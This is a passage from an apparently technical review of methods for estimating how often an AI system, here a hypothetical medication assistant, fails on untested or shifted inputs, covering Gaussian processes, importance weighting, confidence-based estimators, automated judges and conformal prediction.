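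Butler and colleagues tested the score on electricity use averaged over 370 households in a Portuguese city. They fitted a Gaussian process to the first 1,000 readings and predicted the following days, using a kernel that combined a repeating cycle with a correlation that fades over time. The predictions got worse further from the data, and the score fell too. They considered the extrapolation suitable for only a few days, but noted that the exact cut-off was a matter of judgement. Electricity use has a regular cycle that a kernel can describe, but it's not obvious what the equivalent would be for a chatbot's unsafe answers.

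Evaluators usually estimate the length scale from data by choosing the value that makes the observed results most probable. They can check it visually with a variogram. Both methods need many tested points at a range of distances to show how quickly results change.

Different attributes may also need different length scales, since a change of language might matter more than 100 extra words. Moran and Morato give each input dimension its own length scale. *AutoODD* (2025) illustrates the problem. It used a Gaussian process to guide a search for failures in image classifiers, and the search worked better in one test than in another. *AutoODD* attributes the difference to digits lying closer together than colours in the embedding, and suggests rescaling as a remedy.

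A length scale that fits the tested inputs may still be wrong outside them. Evaluators can check for this by withholding whole groups of inputs and predicting their results.

### How the standard deviation can mislead

If the evaluator fixes the kernel settings in advance, the standard deviation depends on where they tested, not on the results. If the single measurement had been 30% instead of 1%, the estimate at distance 1 would rise from 2.6% to about 20%, but the standard deviation would still be 1.6 points. A result 12.5 prior standard deviations from the prior mean should make the evaluator doubt the prior, but the standard deviation doesn't reflect that doubt because the variance formula doesn't include the result. Similarly, the standard deviation is the same whether two neighbouring tests gave 1% and 40% or both gave 1%.

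*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gaussian process to choose which benchmark questions to run on a model, always picking the question that will most reduce the variance of the estimated average score. Because this choice doesn't depend on earlier answers, evaluators can plan a whole batch of questions and run them in parallel. But the rule won't respond to an unexpected failure by choosing more questions in that area. *ProEval* has a separate search for failures that does use earlier results. Re-estimating the kernel settings as results arrive also lets surprising results affect the Gaussian process's standard deviation.

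Far from the data, the estimate depends mostly on the prior mean, which the evaluator chose. With a prior mean of 1%, the estimate at distance 2 would be 1.0% instead of 4.5%, and with a prior mean of 20% it would be 17.4%. All three estimates use the same measurement and have the same standard deviation of 2.0 points. A developer who wants a reassuring result could get one by choosing a low prior mean, so readers of a Gaussian-process estimate need to know the prior and the reasons for it.

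Errors at neighbouring untested points are also correlated, so averaging over many of them does not cancel them out. Suppose the evaluator wants the average failure rate of 1,000 untested conversations and is uncertain about each one's rate by 2 points. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation of the average would be 2/√1,000, or about 0.06 points. But if the conversations are close together, the evaluator is probably wrong about all of them in the same direction. With a correlation of r between any two errors, the standard deviation of the average over n points is:

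s × √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

For r = 0.8 this comes to 1.8 points, about 28 times the figure for independent errors. Kaur applies the same correction to multiple variants of one prompt. Huang and colleagues handle the problem by summing the covariances between all pairs of points, including untested ones. An evaluator who averages only the individual variances will badly understate the uncertainty about a group like D.

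### Pass/fail results

Most safety tests record a pass or a fail for each input instead of a failure rate, so copying the nearest result gives every untested input an estimated failure rate of either 0% or 100%. Averaging ten neighbours isn't much better when failures are rare. If 3% of inputs fail and the failures are scattered at random, about 74% of inputs have no failure among their ten nearest neighbours, so their estimated failure rate is 0%. Using 100 neighbours would reduce the problem, but that is half of the tested conversations in group C, so the estimate would hardly be local.

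A Lipschitz condition makes little sense for individual outcomes. If one input passes and another 0.1 units away fails, L would have to be at least 1,000 points per unit. The condition has to apply to the underlying probability of failure, which evaluators can estimate by grouping similar inputs or running each input several times. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) starts with five responses to each prompt. Its automated labels agreed with human labels on only 80.0% of responses, so filling in results from neighbours can also spread labelling mistakes to untested inputs.

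Gaussian processes can treat passes and failures as noisy measurements of a rate. If the true rate is p, the noise variance is p(1 − p) for one input and p(1 − p)/n for the observed rate among n independent inputs. But the bell curve isn't confined to rates between 0% and 100%. At distance 1 in the example, the 95% range runs from −0.5% to 5.7%.

A Gaussian-process classifier avoids impossible values by passing the prediction through an S-shaped function whose output stays between 0 and 1. The exact formulas then no longer apply, so the evaluator has to approximate. Huang and colleagues found that such a classifier often did worse than treating the results as ordinary numbers. They also tried rounding each predicted score to 0 or 1 before averaging, which was less stable. For the medication assistant, almost every input probably has a predicted failure rate below 50%, so rounding would give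 a badly misleading total of close to zero failures.

More detailed scores than right or wrong can make estimates for untested points more accurate. *BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) estimated benchmark results from a subset of questions, and its estimates were more accurate when answers were scored by the probability the tested model gave to the correct answer. Safety tests often have no single correct answer, so evaluators would have to use graded safety scores instead.

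### An estimator whose confidence falls with distance

*MACEst* (Green, Rowe and Polleri, 2021) describes an estimator designed to become less confident about unfamiliar inputs. It works alongside a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, and estimates the probability that each classification is correct. Green and colleagues argue that a classifier's own confidence is unsuitable for this purpose because it depends on which side of a boundary an input falls. An input unlike anything in the training data can lie far from the boundary and so be labelled very confidently.

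For each new input, MACEst finds the k nearest labelled examples, ordered from closest to farthest, and computes:

local error = Σ eᵢ/dᵢ

remoteness = Σ dᵢ/i

uncertainty = α × local error + β × remoteness

Here eᵢ is 1 if the classifier got the i-th neighbour wrong and 0 if it got it right. (The printed formula uses a symbol that the paper earlier defines as 1 for *correct* predictions, but the accompanying text describes errors.) Close to the data, the formula's value depends mostly on the classifier's record on similar examples. Farther away, the error term shrinks and the remoteness term grows, until the value depends mostly on distance.

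MACEst repeats the calculation for each class, divides each uncertainty by the average across classes, and converts the results into probabilities. If an input is about equally far from every class, the probabilities are nearly equal. Green and colleagues set α and β on a separate set of labelled data so that the stated confidence matches the observed accuracy.

To test MACEst, researchers trained a classifier on images of handwritten digits and gave it 10,000 images of random noise. Four standard methods for calibrating the classifier's confidence mostly gave values above 50%, and around 30% of the values were above 80%. MACEst often gave about 10%, the value for a random guess among ten digits, and almost never gave high confidence. In another experiment, the researchers gradually added noise to the test data until the classifier was right only about 10% of the time. Confidence under the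 standard methods levelled off at around 50%, while confidence under MACEst kept falling with the accuracy.

On ordinary test data, no method was clearly best across the seven data sets. MACEst did relatively poorly on text, which Green and colleagues attribute to their simple measure of text similarity. They also estimate that MACEst needs at least several thousand labelled examples, which could be a problem for safety tests with few failures.

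Random noise is an easy case because it's unlike any digit under almost any sensible measure of distance. A Yoruba conversation could be harder, because if an embedding places it next to an English conversation about the same medicine, MACEst will treat it as familiar. Even when an input is correctly measured as remote, the confidence MACEst assigns depends on the number of classes. If an evaluator adapted it to two outcomes, pass and fail, it would presumably give about 50% far from the data, which is more cautious than copying 1% but no better supported by evidence.

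Some recent work on language models supports the idea that errors increase with distance. *LPDS* (2026) tested models on altered versions of mathematics problems and found that its distance measures strongly predicted whether an answer was correct, while measures based only on the input were generally weaker. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) describes a simple check that evaluators could copy, which sorts the test inputs into ten equal-sized bins by distance from the training data and computes the error rate in each bin.

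Asking a model how confident it is is a poor substitute for such a check. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) trained language models to predict their own accuracy, using five training sets and 38,581 test questions. On questions close to the training data, a model's stated confidence tracked its accuracy. On more distant questions, it increasingly tracked how often the model gave the same answer. A model that always gives the same wrong answer could therefore appear reliable on unfamiliar questions.

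*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) takes a more flexible approach than MACEst because it doesn't fix a formula for how fast confidence should fall as questions become less similar. For each new question, it estimates the probability that the model's answer is correct, using as features the model's results on the most similar past questions and how similar each one is. But if all the past questions with known results are close together, an estimator can't learn from them how the model performs on questions that are far away.

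### Using surrogates to evaluate language models

A *surrogate* is a model that predicts a test's results using far fewer resources than running the test. Huang and colleagues run a language model on a few benchmark questions, then use a Gaussian process as its surrogate to predict its score on the rest.

They measure similarity between questions in two ways. If other language models have already answered the same questions, two questions count as similar when those models tended to succeed or fail on them together. Otherwise, the researchers use text embeddings. They tested both versions on nine benchmarks, running Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1% of the questions in each.

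With the other models' results, the Gaussian process estimated the average score more accurately than random sampling on all nine benchmarks. On the MMLU law questions, for example, its error was 0.6 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for random sampling. With embeddings but no earlier results from any model on the benchmark, it was more accurate on six of the nine. It did worse on DICES, a safety benchmark, where its error was 26.0 points, compared with 10.0 for random sampling. The researchers used a prior mean of 50% in this setting, which may have contributed, because 1% of a benchmark is little data to outweigh a prior.

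The choice of similarity also affected whether selecting questions by variance helped. When similarity was based on other models' results, selecting by variance beat random selection for the Gaussian process on seven of the nine benchmarks. When it was based on raw text embeddings, selecting by variance won on only four, even when the prior mean came from other models. These figures cover one language model, and each variance-based result comes from a single selection of questions, so the exact counts could easily change. But if a kernel's similarities are wrong, its estimates of which questions are most informative will be wrong too.

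Results from other models can mislead if those models are too different from the target model. Huang and colleagues found that a poor choice of source models could increase the error by up to 100 times. Their method therefore groups models with similar results and gives no estimate if the target model's group has fewer than three members. This rule protects against unusual models but does not check for unusual prompts.

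Cordero Encinar and colleagues use a similar Gaussian model. They start from the average score of earlier models and assume that if those models behaved similarly on a group of questions, the new model will too. They stop testing when the estimate is stable and its uncertainty is below a chosen limit. They point out that the estimate in *ProEval* can remain well off the true result even after a large share of the questions has been tested, because it averages the fitted scores instead of combining observed scores with predictions for the untested questions.

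To test what they call extrapolation, they took the ten best models as targets, discarded the next 20%, and used only weaker models to build the prior. Their method was still generally more accurate than the alternatives across seven benchmarks. This is encouraging for developers who want to test a new, stronger model, but the questions were the same for all the models, so it doesn't show that the method can predict results on a new kind of question.

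A surrogate can also be another language model. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters worked well as a surrogate for evaluating a model ten times larger. This reduces the resources needed for testing, but the task is again to estimate performance on an existing pool of questions.

The developer of the medication assistant could use the same idea if somebody had already tested other assistants on Yoruba conversations. Those results would show whether other systems fail more often in Yoruba than in English, which the developer can't learn from distances between prompts. Without such results, the developer has to rely on those from groups A, B and C.

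### Estimating group D

Copying group C's failure rate gives 1.10%, which the table compares with the results of the other methods. Distance is again the number of attributes (language and length) that differ, so D is one step from C and two steps from A and B.

| Method | Failure rate in D | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the nearest group, C | 3% | 1.10% |
| Average A, B and C equally | 1.5% | 1.03% |
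| Inverse-distance weighting, p = 2 | 2.25% | 1.06% |
| Lipschitz bounds, L = 2.5 points per step | 0.5% to 5.5% | 0.98% to 1.23% |
| Gaussian process using C alone | 4.1%, with a 95% range of 0.8% to 7.5% | 1.16%, with a range of 0.99% to 1.32% |

The Lipschitz row uses an L of 2.5 points per step, the smallest that fits the measured rates, because A and C are one step apart and their rates differ by 2.5 points. The Gaussian process uses the earlier prior of 5% ± 2 points and a length scale of one step. It also allows for a sampling error of about 1.2 points in C's rate, which comes from 6 failures out of 200. The overall ranges reflect only the uncertainty about D.

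The overall rates are close together because D is a small part of use, so their agreement doesn't make any of the estimates for D more credible. Suppose the assistant fails in 20% of Yoruba conversations. The overall failure rate would then be 1.95%, above every range in the table, and the rate for Yoruba speakers would be nearly seven times the copied estimate. The Lipschitz bounds would include 20% only if L were at least 17 points per step, and nothing in the results for A, B and C suggests a change that steep.

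A small test would probably have exposed the problem. If one in five Yoruba conversations fails, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 20 independent conversations is about 99%.

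## Estimating an overall rate on a new population without labels

Neighbour filling estimates a result for each untested point, but a developer deciding whether to release a system may need only the overall failure rate on the new users' inputs. The developer may already have these inputs, for example from the logs of an earlier version. They are *unlabelled* if nobody has judged the new system's answers to them. Most research on this problem concerns classifiers, so the number to estimate is usually accuracy, the share of inputs classified correctly.

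Suppose a clinic's software marks every long message from a patient as urgent and every short one as routine. Half the messages in the test were long. Urgent messages made up 60% of the long ones and 10% of the short ones, so the software was wrong 25% of the time. At a second clinic, 70% of the messages are long, and nobody has checked which messages are urgent.

If a long message is as likely to be urgent at the second clinic as in the test (*covariate shift*), the error rate is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31%. But the second clinic may have more urgent cases, while urgent and routine messages each keep the same mix of lengths as in the test (*label shift*). Then about 71% of the messages are urgent and the error rate is 19%. The unlabelled messages fit both explanations equally well, but the software does worse than in the test under covariate shift and better under label shift.

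*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, even with complete knowledge of the tested distribution and the target inputs, an evaluator can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if some assumption determines the probability of each label for each target input. Therefore, no method works for every kind of shift.

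### Reweighting the tested items

*Importance weighting* is the general form of the reweighting that raised the failure rate for groups A, B and C from 0.78% to 1.0%. It relies on covariate shift, and the evaluator gives each tested item a weight:

weight = share of such inputs in the target distribution / share of such inputs in the test

For the medication assistant, we leave out group D for now and rescale the other groups' shares of use so they add up to 100%.

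| Group | Share of test items | Share of use (A to C only) | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: single questions in English | 74.1% | 63.2% | 0.85 | 10 | 8.5 |
| B: single questions in Spanish | 18.5% | 21.1% | 1.14 | 5 | 5.7 |
| C: long conversations in English | 7.4% | 15.8% | 2.13 | 6 | 12.8 |

The weighted failures add up to 27, which is again 1.0% of 2,700.

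Unequal weights make the estimate noisier, because a few heavily weighted items can move it a lot. The *effective sample size* expresses this loss as a number of equally weighted items:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

Here the effective sample size is about 2,420, so the developer effectively loses about a tenth of the data to the correction. The loss grows quickly as the two populations diverge. If long English conversations made up 60% of use and single English questions 15%, the effective sample size would be about 480.

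Even 2,420 is too high for the assistant. The formula assumes that every item's result is equally variable, but the heaviest weights fall on group C, where failures are most common. If we use each group's own failure rate instead, the weighted estimate is only about as precise as one from 1,800 items drawn from the target mix.

When inputs don't fall into clear groups, the evaluator can get the weights from the classifier two-sample test. After training on equal numbers of tested and target inputs, the classifier gives each tested input a probability of coming from the target set. If that probability is 75%, the odds are 3 to 1 and the weight is 3. If the classifier separates the two sets almost perfectly, the weights are extreme and the effective sample size becomes very small.

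Reweighting cannot account for group D. The group makes up 5% of use but none of the test, so the weight formula divides by zero. Choosing a large weight by hand doesn't help either, because there is no Yoruba result to multiply by it. Garg and colleagues' version of covariate shift explicitly requires the support of the target distribution to lie within the support of the tested one.

Software may give no warning when this condition fails. If it rescales the weights of the tested items to add up to 1, it will report a failure rate of 1.0% for all users, which again relies on the "missing at random" assumption. Testing a single Yoruba conversation would make the formula work, but that conversation would have a weight of about 135. The overall estimate would be 5 percentage points higher if that conversation failed than if it passed, and the effective sample size would be about 350.

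### Average thresholded confidence

A classifier usually assigns a probability to each possible label, and researchers treat the highest of these as its confidence. Garg and colleagues introduced *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which turns confidence into an estimate of accuracy:

1. Run the classifier on labelled inputs that it did not see in training, and record its confidence on each one and its overall error rate.
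2. Find the threshold at which the share of those inputs with lower confidence equals the error rate.
3. Run the classifier on the unlabelled target inputs. The share with confidence below the threshold is the estimated error rate.

Suppose the classifier gets 100 of 1,000 labelled inputs wrong, and 100 of its 1,000 confidence values are below 0.62. If 900 of 5,000 target inputs have confidence below 0.62, the estimated error rate is 18%. The estimate can be accurate even if some wrong answers are above the threshold and some correct answers are below it, as long as there are equal numbers of each. This has to hold on the target inputs as well as the labelled ones.

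Garg and colleagues compared these estimates with the true accuracies, after adjusting the classifiers' confidence to match their accuracy on familiar data. For photographs that other researchers had collected to imitate the ImageNet test set, the estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average. The average error was much larger, from 6.6 to 18.3 points, on four tasks in which the categories stayed the same but the target images showed kinds of animal or object that were missing from the training data. Importance weighting based on the classifier's confidence was off by 22 to 32 points on the same four tasks.

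Of the set, those tasks most resemble the assistant's problem with group D. The job is familiar, but the inputs are of a kind the test did not include.

### Agreement between separately trained models

A second approach compares models with each other. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, describe a simple version called generalised disagreement equality:

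1. Train two models with the same design and procedure but different random seeds, which change details such as the starting values.
2. Run both on the unlabelled target inputs.
3. Take the share of inputs on which they disagree as the estimated error rate.

The idea is that random differences in training lead classifiers to give different answers wherever the training data did not determine the answer. When two classifiers give different labels, at least one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. They can also agree and both be wrong, so a low disagreement rate does not guarantee a low error rate.

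Suppose two models are each wrong on 30 of 100 inputs, and on 20 inputs both give the same wrong answer. They disagree on 20 other inputs, 10 where only the first model is wrong and 10 where only the second is. The disagreement rate therefore gives an estimated error rate of 20%, although each model's true error rate is 30%.

### Why the estimates are too optimistic

Roschewitz and Glocker report that methods of both kinds tend to overestimate accuracy under natural shifts. ATC does so because classifiers can be very confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data, and ATC counts their confident mistakes as correct. Green and colleagues gave the same overconfidence as their reason for building MACEst.

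Separately trained models can also learn the same misleading shortcut. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of celebrity faces in which most of the blond people in the training data are women. Classifiers trained on it tend to confidently label blond men as not blond. A second classifier trained on the same faces would probably make the same mistake, so comparing the two would not reveal it.

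Yu and colleagues compared ten methods on 29 shifted data sets, using 1,444 trained models. For each data set, they measured how well each method's scores ranked the models by true accuracy, and called a method effective if the rank correlation was above 0.7. Nine of the ten methods were effective on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with artificial damage such as blur, but none were effective on wildlife photographs from new camera locations.

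The worst results came from three data sets where the target inputs belonged to the subgroup that classifiers find hardest. At most one method was effective on each data set. On chest X-rays of women who were ill, ATC had a rank correlation of 0.05 and the agreement-based method had −0.53, so the latter tended to rank worse models higher. Yu and colleagues then tested subgroups without a strong misleading shortcut, each made up of a single category of object, and five of the methods did not fail in this way. Results on a subgroup therefore seem to depend more on shortcuts than on how small or unusual the subgroup is.

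A rank correlation is also a lenient test, because it depends only on the order of the models. A method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would get a perfect score. Such a method could help a developer choose between models, but not decide whether any of them was safe enough.

### Counting distant inputs as wrong

Roschewitz and Glocker proposed a correction in 2023. If confidence is least reliable far from the training data, an estimator can stop using it there. Their *distance check* works as follows:

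1. Describe each training input by the numbers in the classifier's second-to-last layer, just before it chooses a label.
2. For each input in a separate validation set from the same population, compute the average distance to its 25 nearest training inputs.
3. Set the cut-off at the 99th percentile of these averages, so that 99% of familiar inputs pass.
4. Compute the same average for each target input, and count every input beyond the cut-off as wrong.
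5. Apply ATC to the rest. An input counts as correct only if it is close enough *and* the classifier is confident enough.

The best version sets a separate cut-off for each predicted class, because some classes form tighter clusters than others. Classes with fewer than 20 validation examples use the common cut-off. The check can also be combined with agreement between two models, so that an input counts as correct if it is close enough and both models give it the same label.

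The researchers tested the check on 13 image-classification tasks, with 18 to 259 models for each. They compared it with ATC and with COT, a method other researchers developed at about the same time. COT compares the mix of labels in the familiar data with the probabilities the classifier assigns on the target inputs. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy for some of the shifts.

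| Shift | ATC | ATC with distance check | COT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images from a different site | 2.7 points | 1.1 points | 9.9 points |
| Wildlife photographs from new camera locations | 7.2 points | 9.1 points | 7.7 points |
| Familiar categories, unfamiliar kinds of animal | 18.0 points | 14.5 points | 19.0 points |
| Photographs selected to fool classifiers | 26.8 points | 18.0 points | 31.7 points |
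| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 49.5 points | 16.0 points | 15.2 points |
| Photographs to paintings, cartoons and sketches | 46.0 points | 26.2 points | 12.6 points |

Across the tasks, the median reduction in error was 30% compared with ATC and 27% compared with COT. Roschewitz and Glocker report that their method performed best on 10 of the 13 tasks, including those where its lead over COT was not statistically significant. Adding the check to the agreement method reduced the median error by 13%.

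The improvement needs no labelled examples from the new population, but on the four larger shifts in the table, the corrected estimates were still off by 14 to 26 points. On the wildlife data, the distance check made the estimates worse, because some species were missing from the validation set and the researchers could not set a good cut-off without them. Yu and colleagues left the distance check out of their later comparison, so their results on 29 data sets don't show whether it would have helped on the hardest subgroups.

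### When the pessimism is justified

How much the distance check overstates the error rate depends on how many inputs it flags and how often the system is actually wrong on them:

overstatement = share flagged × (1 − true error rate among flagged inputs)

In one of Roschewitz and Glocker's examples, a classifier looked for cancer in tissue slides from a new hospital. Many of the slides were in a region with almost no validation data, and the classifier got most of these wrong, so counting all of them as wrong gave a fairly accurate estimate. This method is also nearly accurate when a classifier is guessing among 1,139 classes, since almost every guess will be wrong. But if it is guessing between two equally common classes, about half the guesses will be right, and counting them all as wrong will overstate the error rate.

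Unsafe answers are usually rare, so the same rule can greatly overestimate how often they occur. Suppose the check flags every Yoruba conversation, and the developer counts all of them as failures. The estimated overall failure rate is then 5.95%, the upper end of the range that needed no assumption about D, because the rule assumes the worst case for every flagged input. If the assistant actually fails in 3% of Yoruba conversations, the true overall rate is 1.10%, and the estimate is more than five times as high.

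The cut-off causes a smaller distortion even when nothing has changed, since it flags about 1% of familiar inputs by design. This hardly matters for a classifier with 80% accuracy, but it could make the assistant's 1.0% failure rate in groups A to C look twice as high.

Roschewitz and Glocker accept that the check can be too conservative and may reject too many inputs, for example when the inputs shift from photographs to art. They argue that a low estimate that triggers an audit is better than a high one that misleads people into unsafe use. Once someone has validated the system on the new inputs, they can add those inputs to the data used to set the cut-off.

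This is a good argument for using the check as an alarm, because the developer should prefer to be too pessimistic if an unnecessary review takes a few days and a missed problem could poison someone. But it is a weak reason to use the check to compare systems. An assistant that fails in 3% of Yoruba conversations and one that fails in 90% would both get an estimate of 5.95%, so the developer couldn't tell that one was much better, or that a month of work on Yoruba had reduced failures.

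Like MACEst, the check can be too optimistic. Yoruba conversations will pass it if the embedding places them close to English ones, and the developer will still be relying on confidence.

### Accuracy on the line

Some researchers have looked for regularities across many models instead of studying one model's outputs. If they plot each model's accuracy on familiar inputs against its accuracy on shifted ones, the points often fall close to a straight line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, define this pattern, *accuracy on the line*, using a condition from earlier work by Miller and colleagues. For some slope a and a small tolerance ε, every model must satisfy:

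|Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar inputs) − a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted inputs)| ≤ ε

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, about 84% into 1 and about 97.7% into 2. This spreads out accuracies near 100%, where a gain of one percentage point is harder to achieve.

If 30 earlier models have results on both populations, an evaluator can fit the line and use it to estimate a new model's accuracy on the shifted inputs from its result on the familiar ones. But a strong correlation doesn't mean that accuracy stays the same on the shifted inputs. Even if every point lay exactly on the line, with a = 2 a model with 97.7% accuracy on familiar inputs would get about 84% on the shifted ones, and a model with 84% would get about 69%.

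Fitting the line also requires labels from the new population, at least for the earlier models. Some methods avoid this by fitting a line to the agreement between pairs of models. One such method was among the four that did best overall in the comparison by Yu and colleagues. Roschewitz and Glocker object that it can require training dozens of models.

In a 2023 study cited by Salaudeen and colleagues, Teney and colleagues looked at a wider variety of models and found patterns other than accuracy on the line, including inverse ones, in some real data sets. These results are counterexamples to what researchers have often inferred from accuracy on the line, that misleading shortcuts are uncommon in practice.

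Salaudeen and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds within the shifted data. For each data set, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. They then searched for a large subset of those examples on which models with higher accuracy on familiar inputs did worse. They used one set of models to find the subset and another to check it.

On chest X-rays from a hospital system that had supplied no training data, the correlation between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on the new images was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of the roughly 71,000 images, it was −0.60. In a data set of online comments that models had to classify as toxic or not, a subset with a negative correlation contained about half of the examples. In a data set of drawings, the largest such subset contained only 6%.

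Three-quarters of the data can show one trend while the total shows the opposite. In an invented example, the second of two models is more accurate on familiar inputs. On three-quarters of the shifted inputs, the first model gets 84% right and the second 82%. On the remaining quarter, the first gets 40% right and the second 80%. Overall, the first model gets 73% of the shifted inputs right and the second 81.5%, although the second is less accurate on the larger group.

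The search looked for this pattern, so it shows that such subsets exist but doesn't show that an evaluator would often come across one by chance. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, which suggests that the search had found something other than hard or mislabelled cases. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the preprint's abstract that the positive correlation is often an artefact of pooling different examples, but in the abstract of the conference version they write only that it can be.

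They also selected the shifted examples that were farthest from the familiar ones in an embedding. This often gave a positive correlation and missed the subsets that their search had found. The failures came from features that predicted the right label in the familiar data and the wrong one in the new data. An input can have such a feature without looking unusual, so selecting by distance can miss it.

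The medication assistant could get worse for Yoruba speakers while its overall numbers from real use keep improving, because Yoruba speakers make up only 5% of use. If every new version so far has done better on both those numbers and the English test, the developer may expect the next one to be better for everyone and miss this risk.

### Evidence from language models

Most of these results come from image classifiers. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, studied language models on the task of judging how the second of two sentences relates logically to the first. They fine-tuned models from two open families, OPT and OLMo2, on up to 128 examples from one data set and tested them on seven others.

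They wanted to know whether a model that does well on one shifted data set will also do well on another. A simple correlation would mostly show that better models are better everywhere, so they removed that effect:

1. Measure accuracy on the familiar data set and on every shifted one at several points during fine-tuning.
2. For each shifted data set, fit a curve that predicts its accuracy from the familiar accuracy.
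3. Subtract the prediction from the actual accuracy, which leaves how much better or worse the model did than expected.
4. Correlate these differences between pairs of shifted data sets.

No general pattern emerged. Some pairs had a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones. After fine-tuning on the data set SNLI, the largest OPT model got 86.0% accuracy on a second data set, MNLI, and the largest OLMo2 model got 84.1%. On a third data set, PAWS, the OPT model got 49.7%, no better than guessing, while the OLMo2 model got 69.6%. Someone who had compared the models on new data using only MNLI would have chosen the less accurate one for PAWS.

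The study covers one task and models of up to 32 billion parameters, and some of the test data may have been in the models' original training data. Its results still undermine the common shortcut of testing a model on one unfamiliar data set and calling it robust.

A language model's confidence also predicts correctness better after some changes to the prompt than after others. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) tested ways of predicting whether a model's answer would be correct after such changes. On one task, the model's confidence scored 0.93 as a predictor when the prompts became longer, but only 0.49 when the researchers rephrased the template. Predictors based on the internal features that cause the model's answer were more robust, and one of them did best on 8 of the 10 changes.

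### From accuracy to unsafe answers

Importance weighting can estimate the rate of unsafe behaviour without any change. It uses only the results of the tested items and the mix of inputs, so it works the same way whether a result means "wrong label" or "dangerous advice". The distance check can also be used if distant inputs are counted as unsafe, but it then gives a bound on the rate.

ATC is harder to adapt because it needs a score that is high when the answer is likely to be acceptable. The probabilities a chatbot assigns to its words measure how expected the wording is, not how safe the advice is. It could assign a high probability to every word in a sentence that recommends ten times the right dose.

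Rare failures are a problem even with a good score. The assistant failed on 21 of 2,700 items, so the threshold would depend on the 21 lowest scores. The errors that researchers accept for classifiers are also too large here. On the online-comments data, the closest of Garg and colleagues' tests to a safety problem, ATC's estimates were off by about 7 points, which is seven times the assistant's failure rate in groups A to C. That test also involved recognising toxic text written by people, which may be easier or harder than predicting what a chatbot will write.

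Two assistants can give different answers that are both safe, for example when one explains the usual dose and the other refers the patient to a pharmacist. A disagreement therefore doesn't show that at least one answer is unsafe. Someone has to judge both answers to find out, and those judgments are the labels the method was meant to do without. The assistants can also give the same unsafe advice, especially if their developers trained them on similar data.

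Accuracy on the line would need results for several assistants in both English and Yoruba. Even if their failure rates fell on a line, those of a newer assistant with different safety training might not.

The obvious substitute for a confidence score is an automated judge, a second model that reads each answer and decides whether it is unsafe. The developer can correct for the judge's mistakes if its error rates are known:

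estimated failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the judge detects 90% of unsafe English answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. If it flags about 7.6% of the Yoruba answers, the formula gives a failure rate of about 6%. That estimate is correct only if the judge has the same error rates in Yoruba as in English. If it still detects 90% of unsafe answers but wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, the true failure rate is about 3%. If it detects only 30% of unsafe answers and still wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, the true rate is about 20%. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs people who read Yoruba to check a sample of the answers, including some that the judge did not flag.

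## Putting bounds on the error under shift

Average thresholded confidence and the other methods for unlabelled data give an estimate, but no limit on how wrong it could be. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, puts an interval around each prediction from any predictor, however poor. It guarantees how often the interval contains the true value, which is called its *coverage*. The basic guarantee requires new inputs to resemble the tested ones, and later work has established how much of it still holds when they don't.

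### Split conformal prediction

Suppose reviewers score how harmful each of the medication assistant's answers is, from 0 to 100, and the developer has a surrogate that predicts this score from the question. *Split* conformal prediction uses a *calibration set* of n scored inputs that played no part in building the surrogate:

1. Compute the size of the surrogate's error on each calibration input.
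2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. For a target coverage of 1 − α, take the error in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new input, report the surrogate's prediction plus or minus that error.

With nine calibration inputs, the errors might be 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 12 and 20 points. For 80% coverage, the margin is the eighth-smallest error (0.8 × 10 = 8), which is 12 points, so a predicted score of 30 becomes an interval from 18 to 42. For 90% coverage, the margin is the ninth-smallest error, 20 points. For 95% coverage, the method would need a tenth error, but there are only nine, so the interval has no limits.

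The guarantee holds if the nine calibration inputs and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. When the ten errors are ranked by size, the new error is then equally likely to have any rank, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. The guarantee holds even if the surrogate is poor, but its large errors make the intervals wide.

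The 80% is an average over many possible calibration sets. For any one set of nine inputs, the actual coverage varies around 80% with a standard deviation of about 12 points. With 199 inputs and a 90% target, the standard deviation is about 2 points.

High coverage is also easy to achieve when results are pass or fail and failures are rare. A method that predicts "safe" for every input in groups A, B and C is right 99% of the time, so it meets a 95% target without identifying any failures. The developer needs graded scores, as in this example, or a method that calibrates only on failures.

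### Weights for a known change in the mix

If the target inputs come in a different mix, they are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restored the guarantee with importance weights. Each calibration error gets the weight w of its input, and the new input gets a weight too. Because the new input's error is unknown, the method treats it as infinitely large. The share of the total weight that belongs to calibration input i is:

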